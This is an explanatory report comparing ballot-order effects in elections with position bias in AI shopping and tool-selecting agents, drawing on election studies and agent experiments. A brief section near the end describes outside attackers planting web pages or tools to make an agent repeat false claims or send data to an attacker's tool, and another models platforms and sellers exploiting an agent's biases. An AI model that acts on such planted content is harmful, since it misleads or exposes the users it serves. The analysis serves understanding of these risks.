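These averages exclude contests without a significant effect, so they overstate what a typical candidate gained. In the excluded two-candidate contests, three-quarters of the differences still favoured the candidate listed first, but by an average of only 1.14 points.

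Ohio's rotation isn't strictly random, because a precinct's place on the county's list determines the order of names on its ballot. If every second precinct on the list happened to be wealthier, rotation could produce a false name-order effect. Miller and Krosnick checked whether precincts with different name orders also differed in size, registration or turnout. They found a significant difference in only two of 159 tests, fewer than the eight or so expected by chance.

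Four of the 118 contests would have had a different winner under at least one fixed order. Most contests weren't close enough for a gain of two or three points to change the winner.

### California's statewide elections

*Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment* (Ho and Imai, 2008) used California's lottery to study 473 candidates in 80 statewide contests between 1978 and 2002. It compared each candidate's results in districts that listed the candidate first with their results in the other districts. The table shows the average gain from being listed first, in percentage points. In primaries, where voters choose a party's candidate, the gain is a share of that party's vote.

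| Candidates | General elections | Primaries |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| Republican | −0.1 | 2.2 |
| Green | 0.6 | 3.2 |
| Libertarian | 0.2 | 6.6 |
| Nonpartisan | 2.0 | 3.4 |

Democrats and Republicans gained nothing measurable from being listed first in general elections, but both gained about two percentage points in primaries. The margin of error for the general elections is about one point, so a small effect remains possible. For minor parties, gains of a few tenths of a point are large relative to their usual vote. In 7 of the 59 primaries, the benefit of being listed first may have exceeded the winner's margin.

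The general-election result conflicts with an earlier estimate that George W. Bush gained more than nine points from being listed first instead of last on California's 2000 presidential ballot. Ho and Imai traced most of that figure to the way California rotates names. The state draws a random alphabet once to order the names, then rotates them through the districts in a fixed cycle. With seven candidates, each came first in only 11 or 12 of the 80 districts. The districts that listed Bush first happened to have more registered Republicans than those that listed him last. Voters had registered before the election, so ballot order can't have caused that difference.

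When Ho and Imai compared the districts that listed Bush first with all the others, his estimated gain fell to about one point and was no longer distinguishable from zero. They also criticised the earlier study for testing each of the seven candidates separately. If seven independent tests each have a 10% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%.

These criticisms apply less to Ohio. Ohio rotated names through many more precincts, and chance can't explain significant effects in 57 of 118 contests. Chance could still explain some of the individual results for major candidates. In the 1992 US Senate contest, for example, both main candidates gained more than two points in Franklin County from being listed first, but neither had a clear gain in the other two counties.

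### How often does the order decide who wins?

Extra votes change the winner only in a close contest. To measure the effect on who wins directly, Meredith and Salant (2012), in *On the Causes and Consequences of Ballot Order Effects*, counted winners instead of votes in 7,846 California elections for city councils, school boards and community college boards from 1995 to 2008. In many of these elections, voters filled two or three seats at once.

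If order had no effect, first-listed candidates would have won 50.3% of the time, given the number of candidates and seats in each contest. They won 55.1% of the time, a difference of 4.8 points. Being listed first therefore won candidates a seat in about one contest in twenty, or about a tenth of the contests they would have been expected to lose.

The advantage was larger in crowded contests. In two-candidate contests, the first-listed candidate won 53.1% of the time instead of the expected 50%. In the 462 contests with six candidates for three seats, first-listed candidates won 284 seats instead of the expected 231. Candidates in the middle of the list did worst, winning 2.5 percentage points less often than expected, while those listed last won about 1.3 points less often.

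Freeder and colleagues found a similar effect on winning. First-listed candidates were 4.7 to 5.8 percentage points more likely to win than the others, though their share of the vote rose by only about 1.5 points. The two studies aren't independent, because both use the California Elections Data Archive and many of the same elections. Their agreement shows only that the result holds under different statistical methods.

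Meredith and Salant also found that winners who had been listed first on the ballot were 1.4 points more likely to lose in the next election than other winners, and 2.9 points more likely in contests with at least two winners and two losers. This could mean that ballot order sometimes helps weaker candidates win. The evidence is only suggestive, though, because the winners listed first were also somewhat more likely to appear in a later contest for their seat, and stepping down could also be a sign of weakness.

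### The largest effects are in obscure primaries

Darren Grant found larger effects in the 2014 Texas primaries. Each Texas county draws its own ballot order, so a single unlucky draw can't distort the results as it did in California's presidential election. Moving from last to first gained a candidate one or two percentage points in the best-known contests, mostly three to five in moderately prominent ones, and seven to ten in judicial contests. Voters can't use party labels to choose between candidates in a primary, and few know much about judges.

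These figures aren't directly comparable with Ho and Imai's, because Grant measured the effect of moving from last to first, while Ho and Imai compared first place with the average of all the other positions. Grant's method will usually give a larger figure if candidates lose votes with each step down the list. But this difference can't explain why Grant found much larger effects in judicial contests than in the best-known ones.

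Koppell and Steen studied 79 contests in New York City's 1998 Democratic primaries, which rotated the order of names by precinct. According to an overview by the MIT Election Lab, they found that candidates did better when listed first than in any other position in almost 90% of the contests. In 7 contests, the advantage of being listed first exceeded the winning margin, a proportion close to that in California's primaries.

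### Where order has little or no effect

Other research found no consistent advantage for the candidate listed first. The MIT Election Lab reports that Alvarez, Sinclair and Hasen studied California's 1998 general election and found that some candidates lost votes by being listed first. Candidates gained from being last as often as from being first.

Differences in the type of election explain most of this disagreement. In a general election, party labels help voters choose, and Ho and Imai's results for the same state also show no measurable benefit for the major parties. Two older studies that found no effect also covered elections where order should matter little. As Miller and Krosnick explain, one used Colorado ballots that put each party's candidates in a separate column, which made party easy to see. The other covered an election among anthropologists, who voted by post and had time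 to look up the candidates.

The size of the effect doesn't depend only on the type of election. Some general-election ballots in Wyoming start with the party that did best in an earlier election. In later work that the MIT Election Lab also summarises, Grant found that this raised the favoured candidates' vote share by two points or more. That is hard to reconcile with the near-zero effect for major parties in California. Voters may treat a place earned by past success differently from one assigned by lot, but neither study tested this.

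Ballot propositions, which ask voters to approve or reject a law or other measure, give a clearer null result. Texas has drawn the order of its propositions by lot since 1986. Across the 240 propositions from then until 2015, the correlation between a proposition's place on the ballot and its share of yes votes was −0.01, where zero means no relationship. With that many propositions, chance could shift the figure by about 0.13 in either direction, so a weak effect is possible but a strong one is unlikely.

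Ballot order doesn't seem to be the reason California's propositions lose about half a percentage point of support with each step down the ballot. For decades, the state listed the legislature's proposals before those from citizens, and the legislature's proposals were more popular. Voters approved 72% of them between 1958 and 2014, compared with only 37% of the citizens' proposals. When researchers accounted for what voters had told pollsters before each election, they found no reliable effect of position.

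A vote for the first candidate usually can't also go to the others, but a voter who approves the first proposition can still approve all the rest. This may explain why propositions differ from candidates, since settling for the first acceptable option gives the top proposition no advantage. Tiredness is a separate effect that could still make people vote "no" more often further down the ballot.

### Information and party labels

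Miller and Krosnick compared the 118 Ohio contests to find out when order matters. Effects were 1.34 points smaller when the ballot showed the candidates' parties. They were 1.56 points smaller in contests with the most newspaper coverage than in those with the least, after allowing for party labels and other differences. Order also mattered more in contests that many voters left blank, which suggests that voters knew little about the candidates.

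Differences between counties also suggest, though less clearly, that ballot order matters more among less educated voters. For the five contests that appeared on ballots in all three counties, the average difference in vote share between being listed first and last was 3.65 percentage points in Franklin, 1.66 in Hamilton and 1.08 in Cuyahoga. Franklin's region also had the smallest share of voters with some college education, at 52%, compared with 65% and 71% in the other two. But three counties are too few to establish that education was the cause, and Franklin also used different voting machines.

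Laboratory evidence supports the idea that order matters less when voters know more about the candidates. Miller and Krosnick describe a 1974 experiment in which people chose between two candidates. Participants strongly favoured the first when they knew nothing about either, but much less so when the researchers told them the candidates' parties and standing in the polls.

### Salience

People usually learn more about contests with higher salience, meaning more public attention. In *Rational Inattention and the Size of Government*, Firoozi and Carney (2025) used Google searches to measure interest in different local offices. Their data cover about 23,000 California contests between 1996 and 2023, most of them in the same archive that Meredith and Salant used. Being listed first gained a candidate 1.51 points on average. The estimated advantage was 2.30 points for the least-searched offices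 and −0.22, or practically none, for the most-searched.

Firoozi and Carney find the same pattern when they compare offices directly. The effect was close to zero for mayors and as high as four points for public finance officers and school superintendents. They argue that voters put more effort into contests where a good choice matters more. The results fit that explanation, but the lottery randomises only the order of the names. Offices that attract more searches also tend to have better-known candidates, so the comparison can't separate the effect of voters' interest from the effect of what they already know.

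Freeder and colleagues tried to separate low salience from low information by looking at which candidates gained most from being listed first. The ballot-order lottery makes some names more visible without telling voters anything new about the candidates. If voters overlook a little-known candidate because they barely notice the name, moving it to the top should help. If they notice the name but, knowing nothing else, rely on a stereotype about the candidate's ethnicity or gender, greater visibility could hurt.

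Among candidates who weren't incumbents, non-white candidates gained 1.9 points from being listed first, and white candidates gained 1.2. For non-white candidates, the benefit of greater visibility therefore seems to have outweighed the harm from exposure to prejudice. Women gained slightly more than men, but the difference could be due to chance.

The researchers then compared election dates to see whether voters' knowledge made a difference. They expected larger effects when a local contest shared the ballot with a national one, because national contests attract people who know little about local candidates. Being listed first added 1.5 points in presidential elections, 1.4 in midterms and 1.1 when the local election took place separately. The order of these figures fits the prediction, but the difference between the highest and lowest wasn't statistically significant. Meredith and Salant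 also found no clear difference in the effect between elections held alongside statewide contests and those held at other times.

Non-white candidates' extra gain appeared only when local elections coincided with national ones. That suggests visibility matters most when voters know little about the local contest, but it doesn't fully separate the effect of visibility from that of voters' knowledge. Turnout and ballot length also vary with the election date, and local elections aren't randomly assigned to dates.

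It also matters which contest's salience researchers measure, even within a single election. In a presidential election, the race for president receives enormous attention, which can leave a school board contest on the same ballot with less. A ballot-order effect near zero for presidential candidates is therefore compatible with a larger one for school board candidates.

### Incumbency

The evidence is mixed on whether ballot order matters less when an incumbent is running, as it should if voters rely on familiarity instead. In Ohio, effects were 0.32 points smaller in contests with an incumbent, but the evidence for a difference was weak. Ho and Imai found larger effects in primaries without an incumbent and little difference in general elections. Meredith and Salant found no clear difference between local contests in which every incumbent was running again and those in which at least one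 wasn't.

Incumbents can gain more than challengers from being listed first. Meredith and Salant estimate that first place raised incumbents' chances of winning by two percentage points more than it did for other candidates. Firoozi and Carney found that the effect of being listed first on vote share was about three times as large for incumbents.

These findings are compatible because the first set compares contests with and without incumbents, while the second compares candidates. California's ballots usually identify incumbents, and an inattentive voter may take that label as a sign that the candidate is good enough. That voter may stop reading if the incumbent is listed first, but may read on to the incumbent's name if a challenger is first.

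### Settling for the first acceptable name

The most common explanation for ballot order effects is satisficing, in which voters read down the list and stop at the first acceptable candidate. Ho and Imai describe a similar process in which voters stop reading about candidates when finding someone better no longer seems worth the effort. Satisficing may also lead shopping agents to take the first offer.

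If voters satisfice, first place should help good candidates more than poor ones, because a voter who finds the first candidate unacceptable keeps reading. If uninformed voters simply picked the first name, the gain should be about the same for everyone. Evidence from local contests with five to nine candidates supports the first prediction. Meredith and Salant compared candidates at the same percentile among all those in their ballot position, and found that first place was worth 2.5 points at the 10th percentile and 4.4 at the 90th.

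California prints candidates' job titles on the ballot. Firoozi and Carney found that when no incumbent was running, candidates with jobs relevant to the office, such as teachers running for school boards or city officials running for city councils, gained two to four times as much from being listed first as other candidates did. The effects were much smaller for candidates described as lawyers, businesspeople or retired, descriptions that give voters little evidence of whether they can do the job. Some voters therefore seem to look for the first candidate who appears qualified, without comparing all the names.

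But simple satisficing doesn't fully explain the effect of ballot order. Meredith and Salant tested it with elections for several seats. If three seats are open, a voter can choose up to three candidates. A satisficing voter always considers the second candidate, because choosing the first still leaves two votes. The lottery makes the first and second candidates similar in quality on average, so they should win equally often if voters simply satisfice.

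In contests with at least two winners and two losers, candidates listed first won 52.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for those listed second, 43.9% for those listed third and 45.6% for those listed last. The expected rate was 45.5%, so almost all the advantage went to the candidate listed first.

Some voters may not have realised that they could vote for several candidates. Individual ballots from a school board election in Fullerton, California, suggest that most did, as 66% of those who voted in that contest used all three votes. Meredith and Salant also calculated that if everyone cast only one vote, the drop from second place on the ballot to third would be about three-quarters of the drop from first to second under satisficing, whereas it was actually about a fifth.

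Voters might instead pay more attention to the first name or compare the others with it. *The Causes and Consequences of Ballot Order-Effects*, an earlier version of Meredith and Salant's study, reports that candidates did worse when listed immediately after a stronger candidate. This suggests that voters compare neighbouring names as well as favouring the first.

### Reasons for and against a candidate

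Miller and Krosnick propose that voters usually search their memories for reasons to support a candidate, but think less about each name as they move down the list, so they find more reasons to vote for the early names. If voters can think only of reasons against the candidates, the early names attract the most objections and the last one benefits.

This can explain both primacy and recency, so it is hard to test without knowing what voters were thinking. Firoozi and Carney found that the last-listed candidate got a bonus about half as large as the first-listed candidate's in contests with at least five names, but no bonus in contests with three or four. They attribute the last-listed candidate's bonus to the effort of processing a longer list, though their data don't rule out the other explanation. Ho and Imai found little evidence of any advantage for the last name.

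In *Order Effects of Ballot Position without Information-Induced Confirmatory Bias*, Johnson and Miles tested how order affects votes when voters have no reason to prefer any party. Their mock election had 720 participants and six invented parties with meaningless names, each shown equally often in every position. Parties listed first or last received fewer votes than those in the middle. This fits the idea that early names benefit because voters think of reasons to support them, since meaningless names gave voters nothing to base such reasons on.

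The result conflicts with the 1974 experiment, in which people strongly favoured the first of two unknown candidates. The fact that a list of two has no middle may partly explain this. People asked to guess among six meaningless names may also behave differently from voters in a real election, who usually have at least a name, a job title or a party to consider. Still, the mock election shows that less information doesn't always produce more primacy.

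### Fatigue

Voters may also rely on order because they are tired from making earlier decisions. The best evidence comes from Augenblick and Nicholson (2016), in *Ballot Position, Choice Fatigue, and Voter Behaviour*. They used the fact that ballots differ in their number of local contests, so one voter might reach a contest after ten decisions and another might reach the same contest after fifteen. Voters who had made more decisions were more likely to skip the contest, choose the first-listed candidate or vote to keep things as they were. The researchers estimate that 6% of the propositions they studied would have passed instead of failing if voters hadn't become tired.

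This finding is compatible with the Texas lottery results. Augenblick and Nicholson measured the effect of putting more contests before the propositions. The Texas lottery reordered the propositions themselves, which usually makes a much smaller difference to how much voters have to do before reaching each one.

Miller and Krosnick also expected fatigue to increase order effects, but found the opposite. After they accounted for party labels, news coverage and incumbency, order effects were smaller in contests near the end of the ballot than in those near the beginning. They raise the possibility that tired voters begin to choose at random, which would spread their votes over all the positions.

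Augenblick and Nicholson provide stronger evidence than the Ohio analysis because they track the same contest as its place on the ballot changes. The Ohio analysis compares different contests, and those near the end may differ from earlier ones in ways the researchers didn't measure. Fatigue can't explain the whole effect, because candidates listed first also have an advantage in contests that appear early on the ballot.

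### Reading the first place as an endorsement

Voters may treat first place as a sign of quality, which can be reasonable where parties rank their own candidates and put their preferred one at the top. *Cue-Taking, Satisficing, or Both?* (Däubler and Rudolph, 2020) studies elections of this kind. It predicts how people would vote if they ignored position, treated it as a cue, satisficed (settled for the first acceptable candidate they found), or combined the last two. The combination fitted the evidence best, so position seems to have affected both how voters judged candidates and when they stopped looking.

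California officials assign first place on the ballot by lot, so it carries no information about a candidate. Voters may not know this, and some may assume that the first candidate is the incumbent or belongs to the leading party. But the advantage of being listed first persists decades after the lottery began, and it is larger for candidates with relevant job titles. A belief that first place is an endorsement wouldn't by itself explain why job titles matter so much. Surveys asking voters how they think officials choose the order would help show how common this belief is.

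### Campaigns and voting mistakes

Some of the effect may come from how campaigns respond to their ballot position before the vote. *How Campaigns Respond to Ballot Position* (Gulzar, Robinson and Ruiz, 2020) studied local elections in 1,099 Colombian municipalities, where a lottery assigns each party's list to a row on the ballot. Being in the top row raised a list's vote share by 0.9 percentage points, and no other row gave an advantage. Lists in the top row also spent about 12% more on their campaigns.

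The difference in spending appeared only after the lottery, so richer parties getting better places didn't cause it. Gulzar and colleagues use the relationship between spending and votes to suggest that the extra money might account for about 0.25 of the 0.9 points. They call this estimate speculative, because lists that spend more may also be more popular for other reasons.

California campaigns also have time to respond, because the state draws the letters 82 days before an election. In Ohio, a campaign would have to target individual precincts to take advantage of the rotation, so campaign spending is less likely to explain the effect there.

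Voters can also mark the wrong name. Shue and Luttmer (2009) studied California's 2003 recall election, in which voters decided whether to remove the governor and who would replace him. Minor candidates' vote shares almost doubled when their names were next to those of major candidates, and the gains were larger in precincts with more voters who were poor or less educated. The likely cause is that some people meant to vote for the major candidate but marked the neighbouring name. This effect is different from a preference for names at the top of the list.

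## Do the conditions that matter for voters also matter for agents?

Some of the conditions that matter for voters also matter for agents. Both rely on order most when little else separates the options, and brand names can guide agents somewhat as party labels guide voters. The parallel is weaker for salience, because a model receives the whole list however important the choice is. Limits on effort probably affect both, but the evidence on agents is mostly about what they inspect, not how they respond to order. Agents also differ from an electorate because models don't all favour the same position, and copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

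### Information

In Ohio, order effects were smaller in contests that newspapers had covered heavily. GPT-4o showed a similar pattern when Buecheler and colleagues varied products' marketing claims and price premiums. Across 14,976 choices, it recommended the first-listed product 56.3% of the time, an advantage of about 13 points for the first position. With weak claims, such as "A popular choice", the share rose to about 65%, an advantage of 30 points. With no claim and equal prices, GPT-4o chose the first product almost every time.

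Other experiments fit this pattern. GPT-5.4-nano's 72-point gap between identical tools disappeared when only one tool covered the request. In ABxLab, order affected more models when the options' ratings and prices matched.

But information helps only if the model can use it. Wang asked GPT-5.4-nano to choose between two tools for handling a 300 MB file, one with a 5 MB limit and the other with a 2 GB limit. Even without sales language in the listings, the model picked the tool with the 5 MB limit half the time. When the task was to email 120 people and the limits were 3 and 500 recipients, it never picked the wrong tool. Wang suggests that the mix of units made the file task harder, though six kinds of task are too few to establish the cause. An agent that always picked the tool in the same position would also be wrong half the time, because each tool comes first in half the trials.

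Some models hardly use the information at all. Of the 17 models that Cherep and colleagues tested, all but two clearly preferred higher-rated products. The exceptions were GPT-4.1 Nano, which nearly always chose the first product, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which favoured the second by 35 points.

Less information doesn't always mean more primacy, though, either for the agents in ABxLab or for the voters in Johnson and Miles's mock election.

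### Salience

Ballot order has almost no effect in contests for the offices people search for most, perhaps because voters put more effort into choices they think are important. An agent choosing from a list in its input can't save effort by skipping the lower entries, because the model processes every listing no matter how important the purchase is.

When models choose the wrong tool, reading the list doesn't seem to be the main difficulty. *Looking Is Not Picking* examines such failures on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard. In 80% of them, the model gave more attention to the right tool than to any other, compared with 21% expected by chance, which suggests that it had located the right tool. However, attention is an imperfect guide to what drives a choice, and these requests had a right answer, whereas a choice between equivalent tools does not.

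The stakes could still matter to an agent that controls how much work it does, since it might reason for longer or open more pages before an expensive purchase. None of the experiments on agents tested this by varying the stakes while keeping the options the same.

Public attention to a product could also affect an agent's choice through the information the model learns in training. People write more about famous products, so a model probably learns more about them, much as voters know more about prominent candidates.

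### Effort, vague instructions and the cost of looking

Augenblick and Nicholson found that voters who had already made more decisions were more likely to choose the first-listed candidate. A model doesn't get tired, but its developer may limit how many pages it can open or how long it can reason. An agent may also stop early without reaching a limit.

*MemoryArena* (2026), a test of agents on linked tasks, includes an example in which agents shop for a gel moisturiser. GPT-5-mini opened the first search result, priced at $19.99, and bought it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash went back to look at other results and bought the fifth, which suited the request and cost $13.45. GPT-5-mini resembled a voter who stops at the first acceptable name, and it never read the pages of the products lower in the list. One example doesn't show how often this happens.

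Wadi and Ma studied the cost of looking more systematically in Tool-Lab, a simulated shop where a model must request each piece of product information separately. Eight models chose between coffee products. Some had the specific goal of finding the lowest price per unit of weight, while others had a vaguer goal. Requests for information were either free or carried a simulated charge of $10 each. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices*, reports how often the models chose the product with the lowest unit price:

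| Goal | Free inspection | $10 per inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 89% | 29% |
| Specific | 94% | 83% |

The charge reduced the share of best choices by 60 percentage points with a vague goal but by 11 with a specific one. With a vague goal and a charge, the models often didn't ask for the package's weight, which they needed to work out the unit price. They also often skipped the cents, which the shop stored separately from the dollars. Combining dollars and cents into one price field didn't solve the problem, because models could still leave out the weight.

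The drop to 29% may reflect sound judgement. Paying $10 to save a dollar or two on coffee would be a bad deal, so an agent that took the charge seriously had good reason not to look. Firoozi and Carney explain ballot order effects with the same reasoning.

Tool-Lab supports only the first half of the parallel with voters, that agents inspect less when they face costs or vague goals. An agent with less information would probably then rely more on order, but Nordqvist's report gives no results on list order.

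Some evidence suggests that order affects agents less when they have specific instructions than when a user asks only for "a good one." In ACES, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 favored the top row less when the instructions described a price-sensitive user and told the agent to ignore position. Cherep and colleagues also found that agents followed stated preferences closely. When a short profile said that the user valued expert recommendations, agents almost always chose the recommended product. When it said that the user distrusted experts, the recommendation had almost no effect.

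Agents may come to face real inspection costs instead of artificial ones. *Paying to Know* (2026) proposes markets in which shopping agents pay for verified product information. An agent would buy a fact only if it expected the fact to be worth more than its price. The stakes would then affect how much an agent learned, since a fee worth paying for a washing machine might not be worth paying for toothpaste. An agent making a cheap purchase could be like a voter in an obscure election, choosing with little information about the options.

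### Party labels and brands

A party label helps voters who know nothing else about a candidate, and order mattered less in Ohio when the ballot showed party labels. Brands and shop names can similarly help an agent infer missing details. In one example from Song and colleagues, an agent was looking for machine-washable children's clothes under $50, but neither listing showed a price. The agent reasoned that the Walmart item was "more likely to have under-$50 pricing" than the eBay one. In another example, the agent chose a rug from Home Depot partly because it expected that shop to show a clear price.

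A model's stated reasons don't always reveal what caused its choice, but the researchers swapped the site names and confirmed that the names have an effect.

A name can stop a model from choosing the first option only if the model associates something with that name. The server and tool names that Li, Qiao and Gao varied rarely stopped models from choosing the first tool. Like unfamiliar surnames on a ballot without party labels, those names gave little reason to prefer one option over another.

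Relevance matters too. Buecheler and colleagues found that "Recommended by audio experts" was worth a 19.8% price premium to GPT-4o on headphones but only 1.9% on a coffee machine, where a recommendation from suitable experts was worth 21.6%. Similarly, California's first-listed candidates gained more when their job titles were relevant to the office.

Party labels usually send voters in different directions, whereas a model's brand preference can send most of its copies to the same seller. Different models may also share these preferences. Blankenstein and colleagues compared seven models and found that five of them, from five companies, tended to favour and avoid the same tool providers. A familiar brand may therefore make order matter less but give its seller another unearned advantage.

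No one has tested an equivalent of incumbency for agents. The closest might be a tool the agent has already used successfully, or a product the user has bought before. The experiments on equivalent tools and matched products started each choice with no history, so they can't show whether past use or purchases would reduce the effect of order.

### Why 72 points and 5 points are not on one scale

Researchers can calculate the first-slot gap the same way for agents and two-candidate elections, but the two results average over different kinds of choices. Wang's 72-point gap comes from identical listings, so the agent had no reason to prefer either tool. An election result includes all voters, many of whom had decided before they saw the ballot.

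Suppose 1,000 people vote in a two-candidate contest, and 500 have already decided on candidate A and 430 on candidate B. The other 70 have no preference, and 86% of them choose whoever is listed first, the same rate as the agent.

- If A is first, A gets about 60 of the 70 undecided votes, for a total of 560, or 56%.
- If A is second, A gets about 10 of them, for a total of 510, or 51%.

The overall effect is 5 points (7% of 72 is 5.04), even though order had no influence on the other 930 voters. This matches the largest statistically significant effect that Miller and Krosnick found in Ohio's two-candidate contests. Only 3.8% of voters would need to choose like the agent to produce their average significant effect in those contests, 2.74 points.

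The 7% is an illustration, not an estimate of how many voters are indifferent. The same vote totals could come from a few voters who respond strongly to order or from many who respond slightly. In a conditional logit with evenly matched candidates, a utility bonus of 0.1 for the first name with every voter would also produce a 5-point effect. The agent's 72-point gap corresponds to a bonus of about 1.8.

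The same arithmetic applies to an agent's everyday work. If 7% of its tool calls involved two equivalent tools and the rest had only one suitable tool, order would shift about 5% of all its calls, not 72%. Nobody has measured what proportion of agents' calls actually involve equivalent tools.

People can also respond strongly to order when they have little else to go on, as the 1974 experiment with two unknown candidates showed. Cherep and colleagues cite a later study of choices between two items in which people showed a primacy effect of around 30%. These laboratory results are a better comparison for the 72-point gap than election totals.

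### People and models compared

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (October 2026) contains the most recent comparison of position bias in people and models. It mainly studies how agents copy each other, but one part of the experiment measured position bias without social influence. The researchers tested 13 models, with 1,440 agents per model, and gave each agent an age, a country and a taste in music. Each agent saw 48 song titles in random order and chose four whose lyrics it would read.

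Most models spread their choices almost evenly over the 48 positions. Only Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o mini showed a modest preference for early titles, much weaker than the preference people showed.

However, the people and the models did different tasks. The human data came from Music Lab, an experiment published in 2006 in which people listened to songs by unknown bands and could download them. The models read the titles and lyrics of new, AI-generated songs. People could also choose how many songs to try, while the models had to pick exactly four. The researchers treat the human results as a rough benchmark and say that a matched experiment with people is needed.

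The even spread in most models is also compatible with the large gaps between identical tools. The models seem to have had stronger shared preferences among the songs than the people did. The researchers measured how unequally recommendations were divided among the songs, on a scale where zero means that every song got the same number. Without social influence, the models averaged 0.446, compared with 0.187 for downloads in the human experiment. If the models agreed more about which songs were appealing, the order would have had less effect on their choices. The non-reasoning models also ran at a temperature of 1.0, which makes choices more random than the temperature of zero that Wang used.

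ABxLab gave people and models the same 50 pairs of products, and the models most affected by order were affected far more than people were. People preferred the first product by 4 points, but that estimate is imprecise. It comes from 30 people making 50 choices each, and even if all 1,500 choices were independent, the margin of error would be about 5 points either way. Most of the models also showed no clear order effect in this version of the experiment.

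Only the models did the later versions, in which ratings and prices matched, so there is no human result for the choices where order affected the most models. The two studies suggest that a long list may be harder for people, while order may affect many models most in a close choice between two options. They don't show that either group is more sensitive to order in general.

### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

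Most ballot studies that find an effect report an advantage for the first name, but models are less consistent. With two neutral listings in Wang's exploratory study, DeepSeek-V3 favoured the first tool by 60 points and Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured the second by 59. If half of a registry's traffic came from each model, the first tool would lead by only half a point. Someone who saw only the total traffic would conclude that order hardly mattered, though it strongly affected both models.

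Election results could hide opposing effects in the same way. Some voters may favour the first name, others the last, and many neither, so a gain of two points is only the net effect.

Copies of one model vary much less than voters do. They share the same training, and at a temperature of zero they normally give the same answer to the same input. A thousand copies choosing between two identical tools from the same list may therefore all pick the same one, whereas a thousand voters would almost certainly split.

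Errors can also spread when agents see what earlier agents chose. In the main part of the herding study, agents saw how many recommendations each song had already received. In one version, the list was also sorted by popularity. In that version, the songs' popularity among the first 30 agents correlated with their later popularity at an average of 0.93 for non-reasoning models and 0.88 for reasoning models, compared with 0.72 in the human experiment.

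In 15 of the 16 human groups that could see others' choices, popularity moved closer over time to what people preferred when choosing independently. The models showed no consistent movement of this kind. Herding also occurred when the counts were visible but the order was random, so it doesn't depend on position. But the researchers warn that in a popularity-ordered list, even a small position bias could lead a group of agents to settle on whatever happened to be at the top early on. Many shops display review counts and let buyers sort by popularity, whereas ballots don't show a running count.

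## Who could exploit the order of options, and what would they gain?

Whoever sets the order of a list can gain the most from an agent's preference for certain positions. A marketplace, search engine or tool registry can easily rearrange its list and watch how agents respond. Sellers can only buy or earn a better place, and if they compete for it, the marketplace may end up with most of the profit. Outside attackers must first get a page or tool into the list before they can exploit its position.

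In one simulation, buyers lost 37% of their benefit when a platform and its sellers learned to exploit a shopping agent, but that agent was far less sensitive to price than real models are. European rules on ranking probably cover many of the lists that agents read, although lawmakers wrote them for human readers.

### Marketplaces, search engines and registries

A marketplace can charge sellers for higher positions or move up the products that earn it the most. Suppose a shop earns $2 in commission on another seller's product and $6 on its own brand. If moving its own brand up the list shifts 20 of every 100 agent purchases from the other product to its own, the shop earns an extra 20 × $4 = $80. A search engine could also favour its own services, and a registry or host program could list its own tools ahead of equivalent ones.

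A shop can rearrange a list at almost no cost, but if the new order leads agents to buy worse products, customers may return more of them or send their agents to other shops. The new order also affects human customers, unless the shop shows agents a separate page.

The shop also needs to know which position an agent favours, because the corner of the ACES page that GPT-4.1 favoured was a poor place for a product when Claude Sonnet 4 was choosing.

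### Sellers and tool providers

A good position on the page is worth the profit from the extra sales it brings. Suppose a seller makes $3 on each sale and competes with seven identical products. If agents chose evenly among the eight, it would make 12.5 sales per 100 visits. In the corner of the ACES page that GPT-4.1 chooses from most often, it would make 37, and the extra 24.5 sales would add $73.50 in profit. The seller could pay the shop almost $2 for each of the 37 sales and still earn more than it would with an even share.

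But rival sellers can make the same calculation. If their products are equally good, they will bid against each other until most of the $73.50 goes to the shop. The bidding doesn't create new sales, because the agent buys one product per visit whoever wins. A seller profits from buying a place mainly when its rivals haven't noticed what the place is worth.

A seller can exploit the order of options without knowing how the agent works. It can buy a position in the list, count its sales and stop if the position doesn't earn back its price. But it learns more slowly than the shop, because it can't rearrange its rivals' products and the shop can.

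When businesses send offers to agents, a seller can gain by replying first, as in Microsoft's simulated market. The seller needs software that replies quickly, and only has to know that agents tend not to wait for more offers. The advantage would shrink once rivals installed similar software.

Tool providers may have less opportunity to buy a higher position, because a host program may sort its tools by name or by server. A provider that charges for each call would still gain from being listed first, but only when the agent could choose an equivalent tool instead.

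### Outside attackers

An attacker may want an agent to repeat a false claim, recommend a product, or send data to a tool the attacker controls. The main obstacle is getting into the list. A web page has to rank high enough for the search to return it, and a tool has to get past whoever decides which servers the agent can use.

Once a page is in the results, ranking it higher may gain an attacker little. Chen and colleagues found no clear gain from putting planted pages at the top. But order mattered much more in Xiao and Yu's experiment, which paired one correct document with one incorrect one. An attacker who can't see the other results won't know which situation applies.

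However, an attacker may gain far more from one success than a seller gains from one sale. If a single wrong pick by an agent exposes valuable data, a position effect of a few percentage points could be worth exploiting.

### A simulated market in which everyone learns

*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) models what might happen if a platform and its sellers both adapted to a shopping agent. In the model, each learns by trial and error what is profitable, and together they end up exploiting the agent. Tacit collusion usually means that competitors keep prices high without agreeing to do so. Affonso calls this version vertical because the platform and the sellers operate at different levels of the market.

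The market has six sellers with fixed prices. The best product has a quality of 0.90 and a price of 0.49, and the worst has a quality of 0.20 and a price of 0.32. In each round, the platform chooses how much its ranking depends on sellers' payments rather than on quality. It also decides which product gets a badge and whether to add a decoy, an inferior option that makes another product look better. Each seller chooses how much to bid for a high ranking and how persuasively to write its listing.

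The agent is a conditional logit formula, not a language model. It gives each product this score:

U = 0.15 × quality − 0.30 × price + B

B is the sum of the agent's biases. A product gets 0.90 for being in the top three and another 0.40 for being first, while the last product gets 0.15. A badge adds 1.20, a decoy adds 0.40, and persuasive wording adds up to 1.50. A "sponsored" label subtracts 0.35, a penalty that Affonso based on research with people.

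The platform and sellers play 20,000 rounds, mostly repeating whichever actions have earned them the most so far. Affonso ran 100 trials and measured the buyer's benefit (quality minus price) over the last 40% of rounds.

| Who adapts | Buyer's benefit | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (ranking by quality, plain listings) | 0.303 | |
| Sellers only | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| Platform only | 0.222 | −27.0% |
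| Both | 0.191 | −37.1% |

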